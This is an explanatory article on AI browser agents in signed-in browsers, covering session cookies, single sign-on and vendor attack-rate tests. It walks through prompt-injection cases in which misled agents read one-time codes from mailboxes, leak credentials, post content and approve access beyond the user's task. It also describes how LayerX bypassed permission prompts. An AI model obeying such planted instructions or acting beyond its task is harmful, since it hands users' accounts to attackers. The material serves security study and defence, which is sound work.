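# AI agents in signed-in browsers and personal accounts

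## What it means for an agent to work in a signed-in browser

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates to carry out a user's task. Many browser agents work on sites where the user has already signed in, so they can read the user's email or order from the user's usual shops without entering a password. Reordering printer paper is a typical task. The user has an account at an office-supplies shop that has their card and address on file, and the browser is still signed in from the last order. The user types "order the same paper as last time" and leaves the agent to place the order.

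### The agent's loop

The agent works in a loop. According to *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025), a security study of four such agents, the software sends the current page's content and the user's task to a language model. The model returns one instruction, such as to click the button labelled "Continue". The software performs that step, the page changes, and the cycle repeats.

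For the printer paper, the agent might capture the shop's home page on the first pass and click "Orders". On the second, it captures a list of past purchases, finds the paper and clicks "Buy again". It checks the quantity in the basket on the third pass, and on the fourth it reaches a checkout page that already shows the saved card. Older automation tools such as Selenium follow a script that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas a browser agent chooses each step based on the current page, so it can use shops that its developers never tested.

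The software can capture a page for the model in two main ways. It can send, as text, the Document Object Model (DOM), which is the browser's tree of the page's headings, links, buttons and form fields. The model can then pick out an exact button, but it may miss anything that the page shows only as a picture. The software can also send a screenshot, from which the model reads the words and works out where to click. Some agents, including Claude in Chrome, combine the two. Claude in Chrome is an extension, a small program that the user adds to a browser. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists the extension's permissions, which include one for reading page text, one for clicking, typing and taking screenshots, and one for getting the size of the screen so that clicks land in the right place.

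The model usually runs on the provider's servers, even when the browser runs on the user's computer. Each pass therefore sends the provider whatever the page contains, which for the paper order includes a home address and a purchase history. According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, the company stores the page text and screenshots that enter the model's context but keeps no separate complete record of what its agent does in Chrome. The model doesn't need the shop password or the secret the shop uses to recognise the user, because the browser automatically attaches that secret to each request.

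Most products pause the agent before the final click. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Google launched its agent in Chrome, users had to press the buy button themselves. This is a takeover, a pause in which the person operates the agent's browser. In a confirmation, the person only approves an action, and the agent then performs it.

### Sessions, origins and prompt injection

A session is the period in which a website treats a browser's requests as coming from a signed-in user. It begins when the user signs in and ends when the user signs out or it expires. The site recognises the user by a session cookie, a secret value that the browser sends with each request. The cookie shows which account is signed in, but not whether a person or a program clicked.

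Browsers separate websites by origin, which is the scheme, host and port of a page's address. The pages `https://shop.example` and `https://mail.example` have different origins because their hosts differ, and `http://shop.example` has a third origin because its scheme differs. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin cannot read pages from another, so a script on the paper shop's page cannot read the inbox in the next tab, even though the same browser holds live sessions for both.

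The policy restricts scripts but not the person at the keyboard, who can read a message in one tab and type it into a form in another. A browser agent moves information between sites in the same way. AI Central's *Open Sesame!*, a 2026 newsletter article on browser agents, argues that such agents collapse the isolation between sites "by design rather than by exploit". Vendors advertise uses that depend on this ability. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome*, for example, promotes using the agent to read the user's calendar, match the people in it to contacts in Salesforce, a sales database, and draft a log of each call, a task that no script on the calendar page could do by itself.

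Prompt injection is text in a page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Agents are vulnerable to it because the user's request and the page's text reach the model together, and the model has to work out which words to treat as instructions. A review of printer paper, for example, could pose as a notice from the shop and tell returning customers to first confirm their details at a new address. Shapira and colleagues wrote injections of this sort, phrased as help with the user's task. An attacker only needs to be able to post a comment where an agent will read it.

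### The four places an agent can run

The location of an agent's browser determines whose cookies the agent can use. Shapira and colleagues sort agents by whether they run as browser extensions, in a clean browser on the user's machine, or in a remote browser. Agents built into a browser are a fourth group.

| Where the agent runs | Cookies in that browser | Products in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
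| Extension in the user's browser | The user's own, for every site with a live session | Claude in Chrome; ChatGPT's Chrome extension |
| Browser with a built-in agent | The user's own, for every site with a live session | Gemini in Chrome; Perplexity's Comet; Microsoft's Edge |
| Fresh local browser | None at first, then those from sign-ins made there or imported | The browsers inside the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps |
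| Cloud browser | None at first, then those from sign-ins made there | ChatGPT's cloud browser; the remote browser of Google's Gemini Spark |

An extension acts in the browser the user already has open. OpenAI recommends its extension for sites where the agent needs the user's existing sign-in, such as Gmail, LinkedIn, Salesforce and a company's internal tools. When the user installs it, Chrome may ask for permission to "read and change all your data on all websites". OpenAI adds its own narrower controls, and by default the agent asks before it uses each new site.

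A built-in agent has much the same reach as one the user installs. Google states in *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that the feature can use the same sites as the user, "including sites you're signed into". Only the model runs in the cloud, though press reports sometimes call auto browse as a whole a cloud tool. The clicks happen on the user's device, as 9to5Google noted, so they carry the user's cookies. Comet replaces the user's existing browser, and starts to resemble it once the user has signed in to the same accounts and browses in Comet daily.

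A fresh local browser runs on the user's computer but starts without the user's sign-ins. Anthropic added one to its Claude desktop app in August 2026. OpenAI has a similar browser that does not use the user's Chrome profile, according to the company's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. But anything the user signs in to inside Claude's browser remains available to Claude in later tasks on that computer.

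Users can also copy cookies from their own browser into Claude's, site by site, and Anthropic has published two different accounts of the default. Its launch announcement, *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*, says the import leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites (the services that sign a user in to other sites) unless the user adds them. Its help article, *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, describes a list in which every site starts out selected. Banking, email and sign-in providers are labeled and listed first, and the user has to clear the ones to leave out. If the help article describes the current version, a user who accepts the default selection copies their bank session into Claude's browser along with the sessions for every other site on the list.

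A cloud browser runs on the provider's servers, so a task can continue after the user shuts the laptop. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it uses none of the personal browser's cookies, saved passwords, open tabs or extensions. The user signs in to a site through a special form, and the session lasts across tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

Gemini Spark, a Google agent that can work through longer tasks in the background, can use the user's own Chrome or a remote browser, and can switch between them in the middle of a task. If the user's computer goes to sleep while Spark is working in local Chrome, Spark may continue remotely. The paper order would then lose its signed-in session and stop at the shop's login page until the user took over. Pressing Stop in Chrome's side panel does not always end a task in local Chrome. Google warns that Gemini may look for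 another way to continue, possibly in the remote browser, and that the user has to press Stop in Spark's text box to cancel the task completely.

In all four places, the agent needs a session at the shop to place the paper order, and it can then do whatever that session allows. The places differ in which other accounts the agent can reach. In the user's own browser, these may include the inbox and the bank. In a fresh or cloud browser where the user has signed in only to the shop, the agent can't reach any other account.

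### The products in December 2026, and the end of Atlas

Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans, and the extension had passed seven million downloads when AI Central wrote about it. In the desktop app, existing users of the extension keep it as their default for web tasks, while people new to the feature get the separate built-in browser. OpenAI advises users of its coding agent, Codex, to use the in-app browser for public pages and Chrome when a task needs a signed-in account. Both companies thus steer some work away from the user's own sessions, though errands like the paper order need an account.

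Google is still expanding access to auto browse. The feature launched in January 2026 for subscribers to Google's two most expensive AI plans and reached Chrome on Android in May. *Gemini Spark now works with Chrome* (Sood, 2026) reports that at the end of July Google also let Spark use people's signed-in accounts in Chrome. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reports that a Google vice-president announced on December 3 that AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India would get auto browse too. The vice-president had recently used it to fill in a school lottery form of more than ten pages.

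Perplexity had brought Comet to iOS, Android, Mac and Windows by spring 2026, and Samsung ships it on the Galaxy S26 phone. Microsoft builds its Copilot assistant into Edge.

OpenAI used to have a browser of this kind, ChatGPT Atlas. It launched in October 2025, at first only for Macs, and invited new users to import their bookmarks, saved passwords and browsing history. In July 2026, OpenAI gave users about 30 days' notice that Atlas would stop working on August 9. The announcement, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, pointed them to the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. OpenAI has since confirmed the closure in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, which tells former users to sign in to their websites again in whatever browser they choose next. The company now has a product in each of the other three places. Much of what researchers and journalists wrote about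 browser agents in late 2025 concerns Atlas, which nobody can use anymore.

### Three sources of harm

The simplest way for the paper order to go wrong is for the agent to make a mistake, with no attacker involved. It might order ten boxes, pick the wrong size, or report success when the checkout failed. Google lists such errors separately from prompt injection, including adding the wrong quantity to a cart and completing a purchase without permission. It also tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases.

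A page can also mislead the agent, as the false notice among the reviews would. The agent may then carry out each step competently, but for someone other than the user. Google's examples include an agent that takes private information from the user's email and posts it on a public website. This is a different problem from ordinary mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button, and progress on one would not solve the other.

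Other software on the same machine can also take control of the agent. AI Central describes a flaw in Claude in Chrome that the security company LayerX disclosed in May 2026. The extension accepted commands from any script running under the claude.ai origin, without checking whether Anthropic had written the script or another extension had inserted it. LayerX built an extension that requested no permissions and used it to make Claude find a file in Google Drive and share it with an outside address. The command came through a channel the extension trusted, not from a deceptive web page, so training the model to distrust web pages would not have closed the hole. An attacker could not use this route in a cloud browser that runs without the user's extensions.

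Confirmations can help against all three if the user reads them and the attacker cannot turn them off. Anthropic's patch for the LayerX flaw added permission prompts for sensitive actions, but LayerX bypassed it within three hours by forcing the extension into its "Act without asking" mode. A second flaw, which Manifold Security reported the same month, let a malicious extension forge clicks that started Claude tasks. According to travis.media's *Claude for Chrome* (2026), this flaw was still open in mid-July, but the tasks still triggered the confirmation screen for users who had left approvals on.

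## Why a session cookie carries the whole account

When the agent clicks "Buy again" at the office-supplies shop, the shop acts as though the account holder had clicked, because of how websites remember who has signed in. HTTP, the protocol browsers use to request pages, treats each request as separate from the last, so the shop uses a session cookie to connect each new click with the earlier password check.

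### From sign-in to request

The user signs in with a passkey or with a password, sometimes followed by a one-time code. Once the shop has checked these, its server creates a session record and a random identifier for it. According to the *Session Management Cheat Sheet*, a guide for web developers from the security project OWASP, the record can include the user's ID, role, privilege level and access rights. The identifier has to be hard to guess because anyone who holds it can use the session. NIST's *Session Management*, part of the US standards agency's guidelines on digital identity, sets a minimum length of 64 bits.

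The shop then sends the identifier to the browser in a line called `Set-Cookie`. Barth (2011), in *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the cookie standard also known as RFC 6265, gives an example much like this one:

```
Set-Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42; Path=/; Secure; HttpOnly
```

`SID` is the cookie's name, and the string after it is the identifier. The other words are instructions to the browser. `Path=/` makes the cookie valid for every page on the host, `Secure` restricts it to encrypted connections, and `HttpOnly` hides it from scripts.

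From then on, the browser checks every outgoing request against its stored cookies. Under Barth's rules, it attaches a cookie if the host matches, the page's path falls under the cookie's path, the connection is encrypted where `Secure` requires it, and the cookie has not expired. None of these conditions depends on what the request does, so a request to view an old order and a request to place a new one both qualify.

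For the printer paper, the shop might receive something like this:

```
POST /checkout/place-order HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Cookie: SID=31d4d96e407aad42
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

item=A4-paper&quantity=1&card=saved&form_token=8f2c61
```

The shop looks up the identifier, finds the session record and charges the card on that account. The request contains the order, but not the task the user set, a spending limit, or who clicked. If the agent had mistakenly entered a quantity of ten, the shop could not have known that the user wanted one. Real requests have more lines, including one that identifies the browser, but an agent clicking in the user's own Chrome ordinarily sends the same lines as the user.

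Barth calls this arrangement ambient authority. The address in a request identifies what to act on, and the cookie supplies the right to act on it. The browser adds the cookie no matter who chose the address, so if an attacker chose it, the server may carry out the request with the user's rights. Security researchers call a program in the browser's position a confused deputy, because it holds authority from one party and takes directions from another.

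The standard does not require a session to cover the whole account. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the revision of Barth's text, leaves the meaning of each cookie to the server. A shop could create a record that lets its holder repeat past orders and do nothing else. At an ordinary sign-in, however, the shop has just identified the account holder, so it gives the session the account holder's rights. The revision would not change this. In *Protocol Action* (2025), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standard, announced that it had approved the revision, though the editors' copy from November 2026 is still labelled a draft.

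Cookies have limits, but these are too coarse to confine a session to the paper order. The `Path` setting tells the browser to send a cookie to only one part of a site, but Bingler and colleagues warn developers not to rely on it for security, partly because some browsers let a page on one path read cookies stored for another. The `Domain` setting widens a cookie's reach to every subdomain, so a company that runs mail, documents and payments under one domain can sign a user in to all of them with a single cookie. Bingler and colleagues also suggest two weeks as a reasonable life for a session identifier and 400 days as the most a browser should normally allow, while the paper order takes a few minutes.

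### Protections against other sites and stolen cookies

Developers have spent years hardening session cookies, mostly against two kinds of attack, and a browser agent carries out neither. In one, an attacker tries to misuse the cookie from a hostile website or script. In the other, an attacker steals the cookie and uses it on a different computer.

`HttpOnly` stops scripts from reading the cookie, so an attacker who inserts a script into the shop's page cannot use it to send the cookie elsewhere. The agent doesn't need to read the cookie, because the browser attaches it to requests automatically.

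The `SameSite` setting addresses cross-site request forgery, in which a user visits a hostile page containing a hidden form that submits an order to a shop. Without protection, the browser attaches the shop's cookie and the order goes through. With `SameSite=Lax`, the browser leaves the cookie off such a form but still sends it when the user follows an ordinary link to the shop. `SameSite=Strict` withholds it in both cases. When an agent opens the shop and uses its checkout page, the requests are same-site, so the browser attaches the cookie under either setting. Even if the agent arrives through a link on a hostile page, `Strict` affects only the first page it loads, because its next click on a link within the shop counts as same-site.

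Many sites add an anti-forgery token, an unpredictable value that the site places in its own form and checks when the form comes back. In the sample request, this is `form_token`. The same-origin policy stops a hostile page's scripts from reading the token in the shop's pages, so the hostile page's forged order fails. The agent loads the genuine form with the token already in it, so its order passes the check. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) also concludes that a defence tying a request to the site's real form cannot separate the agent's request from the user's.

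Hossen also tested what a misled agent can do from this position. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on the page said that work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agent followed the link to another site and pressed "Approve access" for an outside application. In a second scenario, the page supplied a web address, and the agent registered it to receive the account's billing events. The unauthorised action went through in all 73 attack runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, two models that were no longer the newest. The test server had no login and treated every request as part of the user's session, so the experiment measures what an agent does once a site accepts its session, but not how often a real site would ask for a further check.

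Hossen could block these actions at the service, but only with information that the session did not contain. An ordinary request does not describe the user's task, so before each run Hossen gave the service a list of exactly which approvals or addresses the task authorised. The agents still followed the malicious notes, but the service rejected their requests in all 70 attack runs. It allowed the action in all 73 control runs in which the user had asked for it.

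### Device Bound Session Credentials

A newer protection, Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), is designed to limit the use of stolen cookies. Malware can copy a browser's cookies and send them to an attacker, who can then use the victim's accounts without a password. With DBSC, the browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys when the session starts. It gives the public key to the site and keeps the private key in the computer's security hardware, which does not release it. The site issues only short-lived cookies, and the browser must prove it still has the private key before the site replaces an expired one, so a stolen cookie soon stops working.

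*Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) reports a significant reduction in session theft for the Google sessions that Device Bound Session Credentials protects. Chrome introduced the feature gradually on Windows from version 145 and on macOS from version 147, according to Google's release notes, cited in Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*.

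Binding a session to a device lets a site check that the user stays on the same device throughout the session (Rubery, *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows*). An agent in the user's own browser is on that device, so if a cookie expires in the middle of the paper order, Chrome renews it in the background and the agent carries on. The W3C specification, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), lists a related gap among its non-goals: the method does not prevent an attacker who is present on the user's device from using the session there. A site can choose which of its addresses a bound session covers, but that choice determines where the browser must renew the cookie, not which actions the session allows.

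DBSC could still affect agents that run somewhere else. If a user copies a bound cookie from Chrome into an agent's separate browser, the copy will probably stop working when it expires, unless that browser can also use the key. The user would then have to sign in again in the agent's browser, and the new session would also have the account's full rights.

### How one session opens other accounts

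An agent can reach more than the sites where the user is currently signed in. It can use some sessions to get into other accounts, and a mailbox to get into most of them. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023) cites research by Li and colleagues in which email reset was the most popular way to recover an account.

Suppose the user has signed out of the bank but not out of email. An agent misled by a malicious page could open the bank's login page, click "Forgot password" and enter the email address shown in the mailbox. It could then open the link the bank emails, choose a new password and sign in. A bank may well demand a second factor that the agent can't supply, but many accounts with weaker protection would not. According to *Web password recovery* (2018), a third party who receives a reset message could use it to take control of the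 account. *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025), a study of top-ranked websites, found four that had no separate reset process and instead emailed a link to a valid session.

The mailbox also receives codes that sites send when a sign-in looks suspicious. With risk-based authentication, a site asks for further proof when details such as the internet address or browser seem unusual. In 2020, sites with advanced versions of this system mostly verified the person by email, according to *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020). An agent with the mailbox open can read the code. Hossen mentions a disclosed attack on a commercial browser in which the agent read a one-time password from the user's signed-in email and posted it publicly.

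Single sign-on gives the agent a faster way into other sites. When the agent clicks "Continue with work account" on an expenses site, that site sends the browser to the identity provider, the service that runs the user's work account. The provider recognises its own session cookie and confirms the user's identity to the expenses site, which then starts its own session. The agent may never see a password field because, according to the W3C specification, most identity providers do not ask signed-in users for a password.

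The new session can also outlast the one used to open it. NIST explains that the provider and each site manage their sessions separately, so signing out of the work account does not by itself end the session on the expenses site. A user who wants to withdraw an agent's access after a task may have to end several sessions.

Single sign-on also complicates using a separate browser for each task. If the user signs in to the paper shop through a Google or work account, the fresh browser may also hold a session with the identity provider. An agent that was supposed to have access only to the shop can then try "Continue with" buttons on other sites. Signing in with a password used only for the shop avoids this.

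### Where sites ask for the password again

Websites already require re-authentication for some actions in a signed-in session, meaning the user must repeat some or all of the sign-in. Changing a password is the clearest case. In the 2025 study of password updates, 80 of 96 websites with a password-change form required the current password to set a new one. An agent with the session cookie but not the password could shop on such a site but could not use that form to lock the owner out.

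Some sites accept the cookie for some actions but not for others during a single visit, which is the closest thing to a partial session that most people have today. The server enforces this limit no matter how badly the agent has been misled. A confirmation prompt in the agent's own software lacks that protection, as LayerX showed by bypassing Claude's permission prompts.

The sites chose these dividing lines for other reasons, though. NIST describes re-authentication as a way to confirm that the person hasn't walked away without logging out. Its guidelines call for an overall time limit on the session and a shorter inactivity limit, which is intended to close unattended sessions and resets with any activity. A site that cannot tell the agent's clicks from the user's would count both as activity, so the agent could keep the session open for hours after the user had left, until the overall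 limit ran out.

Shops often don't require a second password for purchases, because they want repeat orders to be easy. This makes the paper order easier, and it would do the same for a laptop order. The password rule is also the same for every task, so a user can't require a password above $50 for today's errand unless the shop offers that setting.

If the agent pauses at a security page and the user takes over to type the password, the agent may gain additional rights when the user hands control back. This happens if the site records the check in the existing session, and the rights may last for several minutes. An agent with access to the user's mailbox can also get around the check by using a password reset link, which, unlike the password-change form, does not require the old password. Changing the password afterwards may not remove the agent, since only 21 websites in the 2025 study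 immediately ended the session when the user did so.

Bingler and colleagues describe a design that would separate reading from making changes more systematically. The site sets one cookie for each. When a user arrives through a link in an email, the browser sends the reading cookie but withholds the one for making changes, which uses `SameSite=Strict`. If the user then tries to change something without the second cookie, the site asks for a new sign-in. They propose this to stop emailed links from leading to confusing error pages, and a browser that holds both cookies would send both for an agent working inside the site. Still, a site built this way would already distinguish reading from making changes, and any session with fewer rights would need that distinction.

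### What the printer-paper order needs

The table compares the rights the paper order needs with the rights an ordinary shop session and an ordinary mailbox session provide. The shop is imaginary, and real shops vary in which actions need a further check.

| Right | Needed for the paper order | Given by the shop session | Given by the mailbox session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read past orders | The last order for paper | Every order on the account | Receipts from every shop |
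| Choose goods | The same paper, one box | Anything the shop sells | None |
| Pay with the saved card | One payment near the last price | Repeated payments, up to the shop's or card issuer's limits | None |
| Choose a delivery address | The saved address | Any address, perhaps after a further check | None |
| Change the password | None | Usually with the current password | The reset link, when the shop sends one |
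| Read messages | None | Messages from the shop | All stored mail |
| Send messages as the user | None | Messages to the shop | Messages to anyone |
| Enter other accounts | None | Usually none | Accounts that accept an emailed link or code |
| Time | A few minutes | Until sign-out or expiry, often days or weeks | Until sign-out or expiry, often days or weeks |

Placing the order doesn't require access to the mailbox, so using a browser without the email session removes the whole last column. The shop column stays the same, because an agent with only the shop's cookie can still buy the wrong goods or buy the right ones ten times. To narrow that column, either the shop has to limit what the session allows or something has to check what the agent does with it.

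The rows also differ in how easily a shop could limit them. Its server can easily enforce a rule against new delivery addresses, because the order includes the address. A rule allowing only "the same paper as last time" is harder to enforce, because the shop would have to work out which past order the user meant and whether a new pack size counts as the same product. A spending limit falls in between, since the shop can enforce it but the user has to set the amount.

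### Why sites built sessions this way

For most of the web's history, a session connected one person with one browser. The person who signed in already had full rights to the account, so a session with fewer rights would have protected them only from their own actions. It would also have blocked them whenever they exceeded its limits, until they signed in again.

Sites came to let one sign-in cover many actions because it was convenient. NIST prefers sessions to repeated password requests because people tire of them and look for workarounds, which weaken the check. A site that split an account into many small permissions, each with its own prompt, would have run into the same problem.

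The shop's programmers would also have had to list the separate rights, give users a way to choose among them, and check the session's limits on every page that changes something. One advantage of DBSC, according to Ackerman and colleagues, is that a site can adopt it by adding two addresses on its server while the rest of the site keeps using ordinary cookies. DBSC can be that easy to add because it doesn't change the permissions attached to the cookie.

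The 2011 cookie standard set out to document how sites were already using cookies, because none of the three earlier descriptions, Barth notes, matched actual practice. It also suggests a different approach, in which the address itself contains a secret that grants access to one thing. Someone with the secret address of an invoice could open that invoice and nothing else on the account. Barth cautions that this is no cure-all. Websites do use it for password resets, where the emailed link lets anyone who has it set a new password without a cookie, which is why an agent with access to the mailbox can do so much.

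Sites have built limited access for other companies' software using the OAuth standard, which lets an app receive a token with named scopes, such as permission to read a calendar but not change it. NIST tells sites not to treat such a token alone as a sign that the person is present. A browser agent instead uses the person's own session cookie, which has no scopes, and sites treat requests made with that cookie as coming from the person.

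## What happens when a signed-in agent is misled

An attacker who misleads a signed-in agent can use the user's accounts without stealing a password or a cookie. Researchers have demonstrated this on agents from Perplexity, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies.

### The Comet mailbox attack

In July 2025, staff at Brave, a browser company developing its own AI assistant, found that a comment on a public web page could make Comet take a code from the user's mailbox. In the demonstration, which Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. A comment on the post contained hidden instructions, and Comet sent the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request.

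The agent first opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It used the address to start a new sign-in to Perplexity, which emailed a one-time code. The user was already signed in to Gmail, so the agent could open the mailbox and read the code. It then posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could collect them and take over the Perplexity account, all without the user doing anything after the first click.

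The agent only needed to read one public page to summarise the post, but it also used the user's permissions to read mail and post on Reddit.

Brave reported the flaw on July 25, and Perplexity had a first fix two days later. Brave tested the fix the next day and found it incomplete. A later version passed Brave's test on August 13, and Brave published its findings a week after that. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

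Chaikin and Sahib proposed four changes to agents in general. The browser should keep the user's instructions apart from page text, check each action against the user's request, and ask the user before sensitive steps such as sending an email. It should also keep agent features separate from ordinary browsing, since it doesn't need access to an email account to summarise a Reddit discussion. The first two proposals work only if a model or classifier judges the text or the action correctly, while the fourth limits the damage even when the model is wrong.

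OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released Atlas, according to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, a later post from Brave's side. Brave later found similar flaws in other browsers. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison quotes Brave's conclusion that the problem is "a systemic challenge" for AI browsers, not an isolated fault in Comet.

### Results of the "Mind the Web" study

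Shapira and colleagues tested four agents on a travel website they had built. They posted malicious comments on the site, then gave the agents harmless tasks such as summarising a page.

The damage depended on where each agent ran. Do Browser, an extension with access to the user's sessions, posted a false confession of theft on Twitter and joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on. It also sent the researchers' server a Facebook password that the browser had filled in automatically. OpenOperator ran in a remote browser with none of the user's sessions, and the attack only made the agent reload a page for several minutes until it crashed.

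OpenAI's Operator, an early cloud agent, had confirmation prompts for actions such as submitting forms. When the user asked only for a summary, the researchers found it much harder to make Operator post a comment without approval. But when the user added that they were going for coffee and wanted the task handled "end-to-end", Operator took this as permission to post and left an embarrassing comment from the user's account without asking.

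The study is often quoted for its success rates of 80% to 100%, which come from a narrower experiment. The researchers ran Browser Use, an agent that starts in a clean local browser, with several models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and made 20 attempts for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that stalled the agent or sent it to another site succeeded 90% to 100% of the time, and those that took a local file or posted on social media succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. For the harder attacks, the researchers sometimes had to reword the text first. The percentages therefore measure how reliably a prepared attack worked on models that are now old, not how often an agent would encounter one.

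All actions on outside services used test accounts. The researchers reported the flaws to the four developers, and Browser Use replied that protection would need other layers, such as lists of permitted sites and accounts with limited rights.

### LayerX's tests on six products

LayerX, which disclosed the Google Drive flaw in Claude's extension, also showed that an agent could give away credentials while playing a game. Mascellino reported the results in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (June 2026). The researchers built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and asked each agent to win. Once an agent had accepted that the usual rules did not apply, the puzzle sent it to a GitHub repository where the user was signed in. The agent copied login credentials from the repository and gave them to the attacker as the last move in the game.

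All six products failed: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Claude's Chrome extension, and the smaller browsers Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem and Perplexity closed the report without acting on it. Anthropic's attempted patch failed, and the other three companies did not reply.

LayerX sent its reports between October 2025 and January 2026, so the tests are weak evidence about models released since then. Atlas has also closed. The attack required a user to let an agent play a game on an unfamiliar page, which is a less common request than the page summary in Brave's demonstration.

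LayerX recommends requiring the user's confirmation before an agent reads data in a signed-in account. Many confirmations come later, when the agent is about to send or buy something. In the GitHub test, an earlier confirmation would have given the user a chance to notice that a puzzle had led the agent to a private repository. But requiring confirmation before reading would also interrupt every legitimate task that begins by reading the user's mail.

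### Demonstrations and harm to real users

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs presented attacks in which a user asks an agent to sort the mail and a message in the inbox takes control of the agent. Antipov (2026) reports in *Письмо в ящике, хаос в браузере* that the agent can then read private files, send data to the attacker or take over accounts. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that had broken AI agents within ten days in July, one of them using Claude's Chrome extension. Attackers can also get in through malicious extensions, as The Hacker News describes in *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026).

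A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but not that a criminal has used it. Brave, Shapira and colleagues, and LayerX all describe attacks that they staged themselves, and the credentials in LayerX's test were a harmless text file that it had put in the repository. Yet the OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classifies the harm in the LayerX case as "direct and realized". The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated". Counting such entries as evidence of losses will overstate how many users attackers have harmed.

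Real losses would also be hard to identify, because the shop's records would look the same as for a genuine purchase. A customer who received ten boxes of paper might think the agent had simply ordered the wrong quantity, and the malicious review might be gone by then. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

### Attack rates from Anthropic

Vendors test their agents by exposing them to prompt injections and counting how often the agents obey. When Anthropic began its Chrome pilot in August 2025, it reported that new safeguards had cut the attacks' success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. In 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* reported a rate of less than 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards.

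Anthropic changed its tests over that time, so the percentages don't form a single trend. For the launch of Claude Opus 4.5, it used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The later browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Professional testers wrote the attacks, Anthropic kept the environments out of the model's training, and a program checked whether each attack had worked. Anthropic also chose environments where the agent was certain to see the attack.

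The table gives the results for models using extended reasoning. "Auto mode" adds two safeguards to the model. One scans incoming pages for hidden instructions, and the other blocks actions that look dangerous.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Successful attempts, auto mode | Environments breached, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
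| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

The 0.08% for Opus 4.8 is one successful attack in 1,290 attempts. Most of the protection came from the safeguards, since nearly a third of the attacks on the same model succeeded without them. More capable models were not always more resistant. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models.

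Anthropic notes that Claude Cowork, the product it used for the test, always scans incoming pages, even with auto mode off. Someone who turns auto mode off therefore has more protection than in the test of the model without safeguards, but less than in the test with the full set.

These models are no longer Anthropic's newest. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later system card, reports further improvement in resistance to indirect injection, which reaches an agent through pages, messages and files.

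### Attack rates from OpenAI and comparisons between companies

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from an automated attacker that the company also uses in training. Indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, compared with 3.77% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic cautions in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* that such percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in ordinary use.

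Both companies also ran attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm that collects them through public competitions. Using 1,130 attacks, Anthropic estimated a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 for an attacker with 15 attempts. OpenAI reported an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra with safeguards, using 1,810 attacks. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the tests were not equally hard, and the 2.0% and 8.5% results don't show that Opus 5 is four times safer than Astra. Anthropic also included Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in its comparison, but warned that its result is not directly comparable because contestants had used that model to develop the attacks.

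A single well-placed injection can succeed much more often than these averages. Attacks on GPT-5.5 had a 20.8% success rate within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison, but every attack on it succeeded in Hossen's access-approval experiment, where obeying the malicious note appeared to be part of the agent's task.

### Repeated exposure

Even a very low rate can add up if an agent meets many attacks. If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attacks is:

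1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 0.08%, *p* is 0.0008. For 1,000 attacks, the result is 1 − 0.9992^1000, or about 55%.

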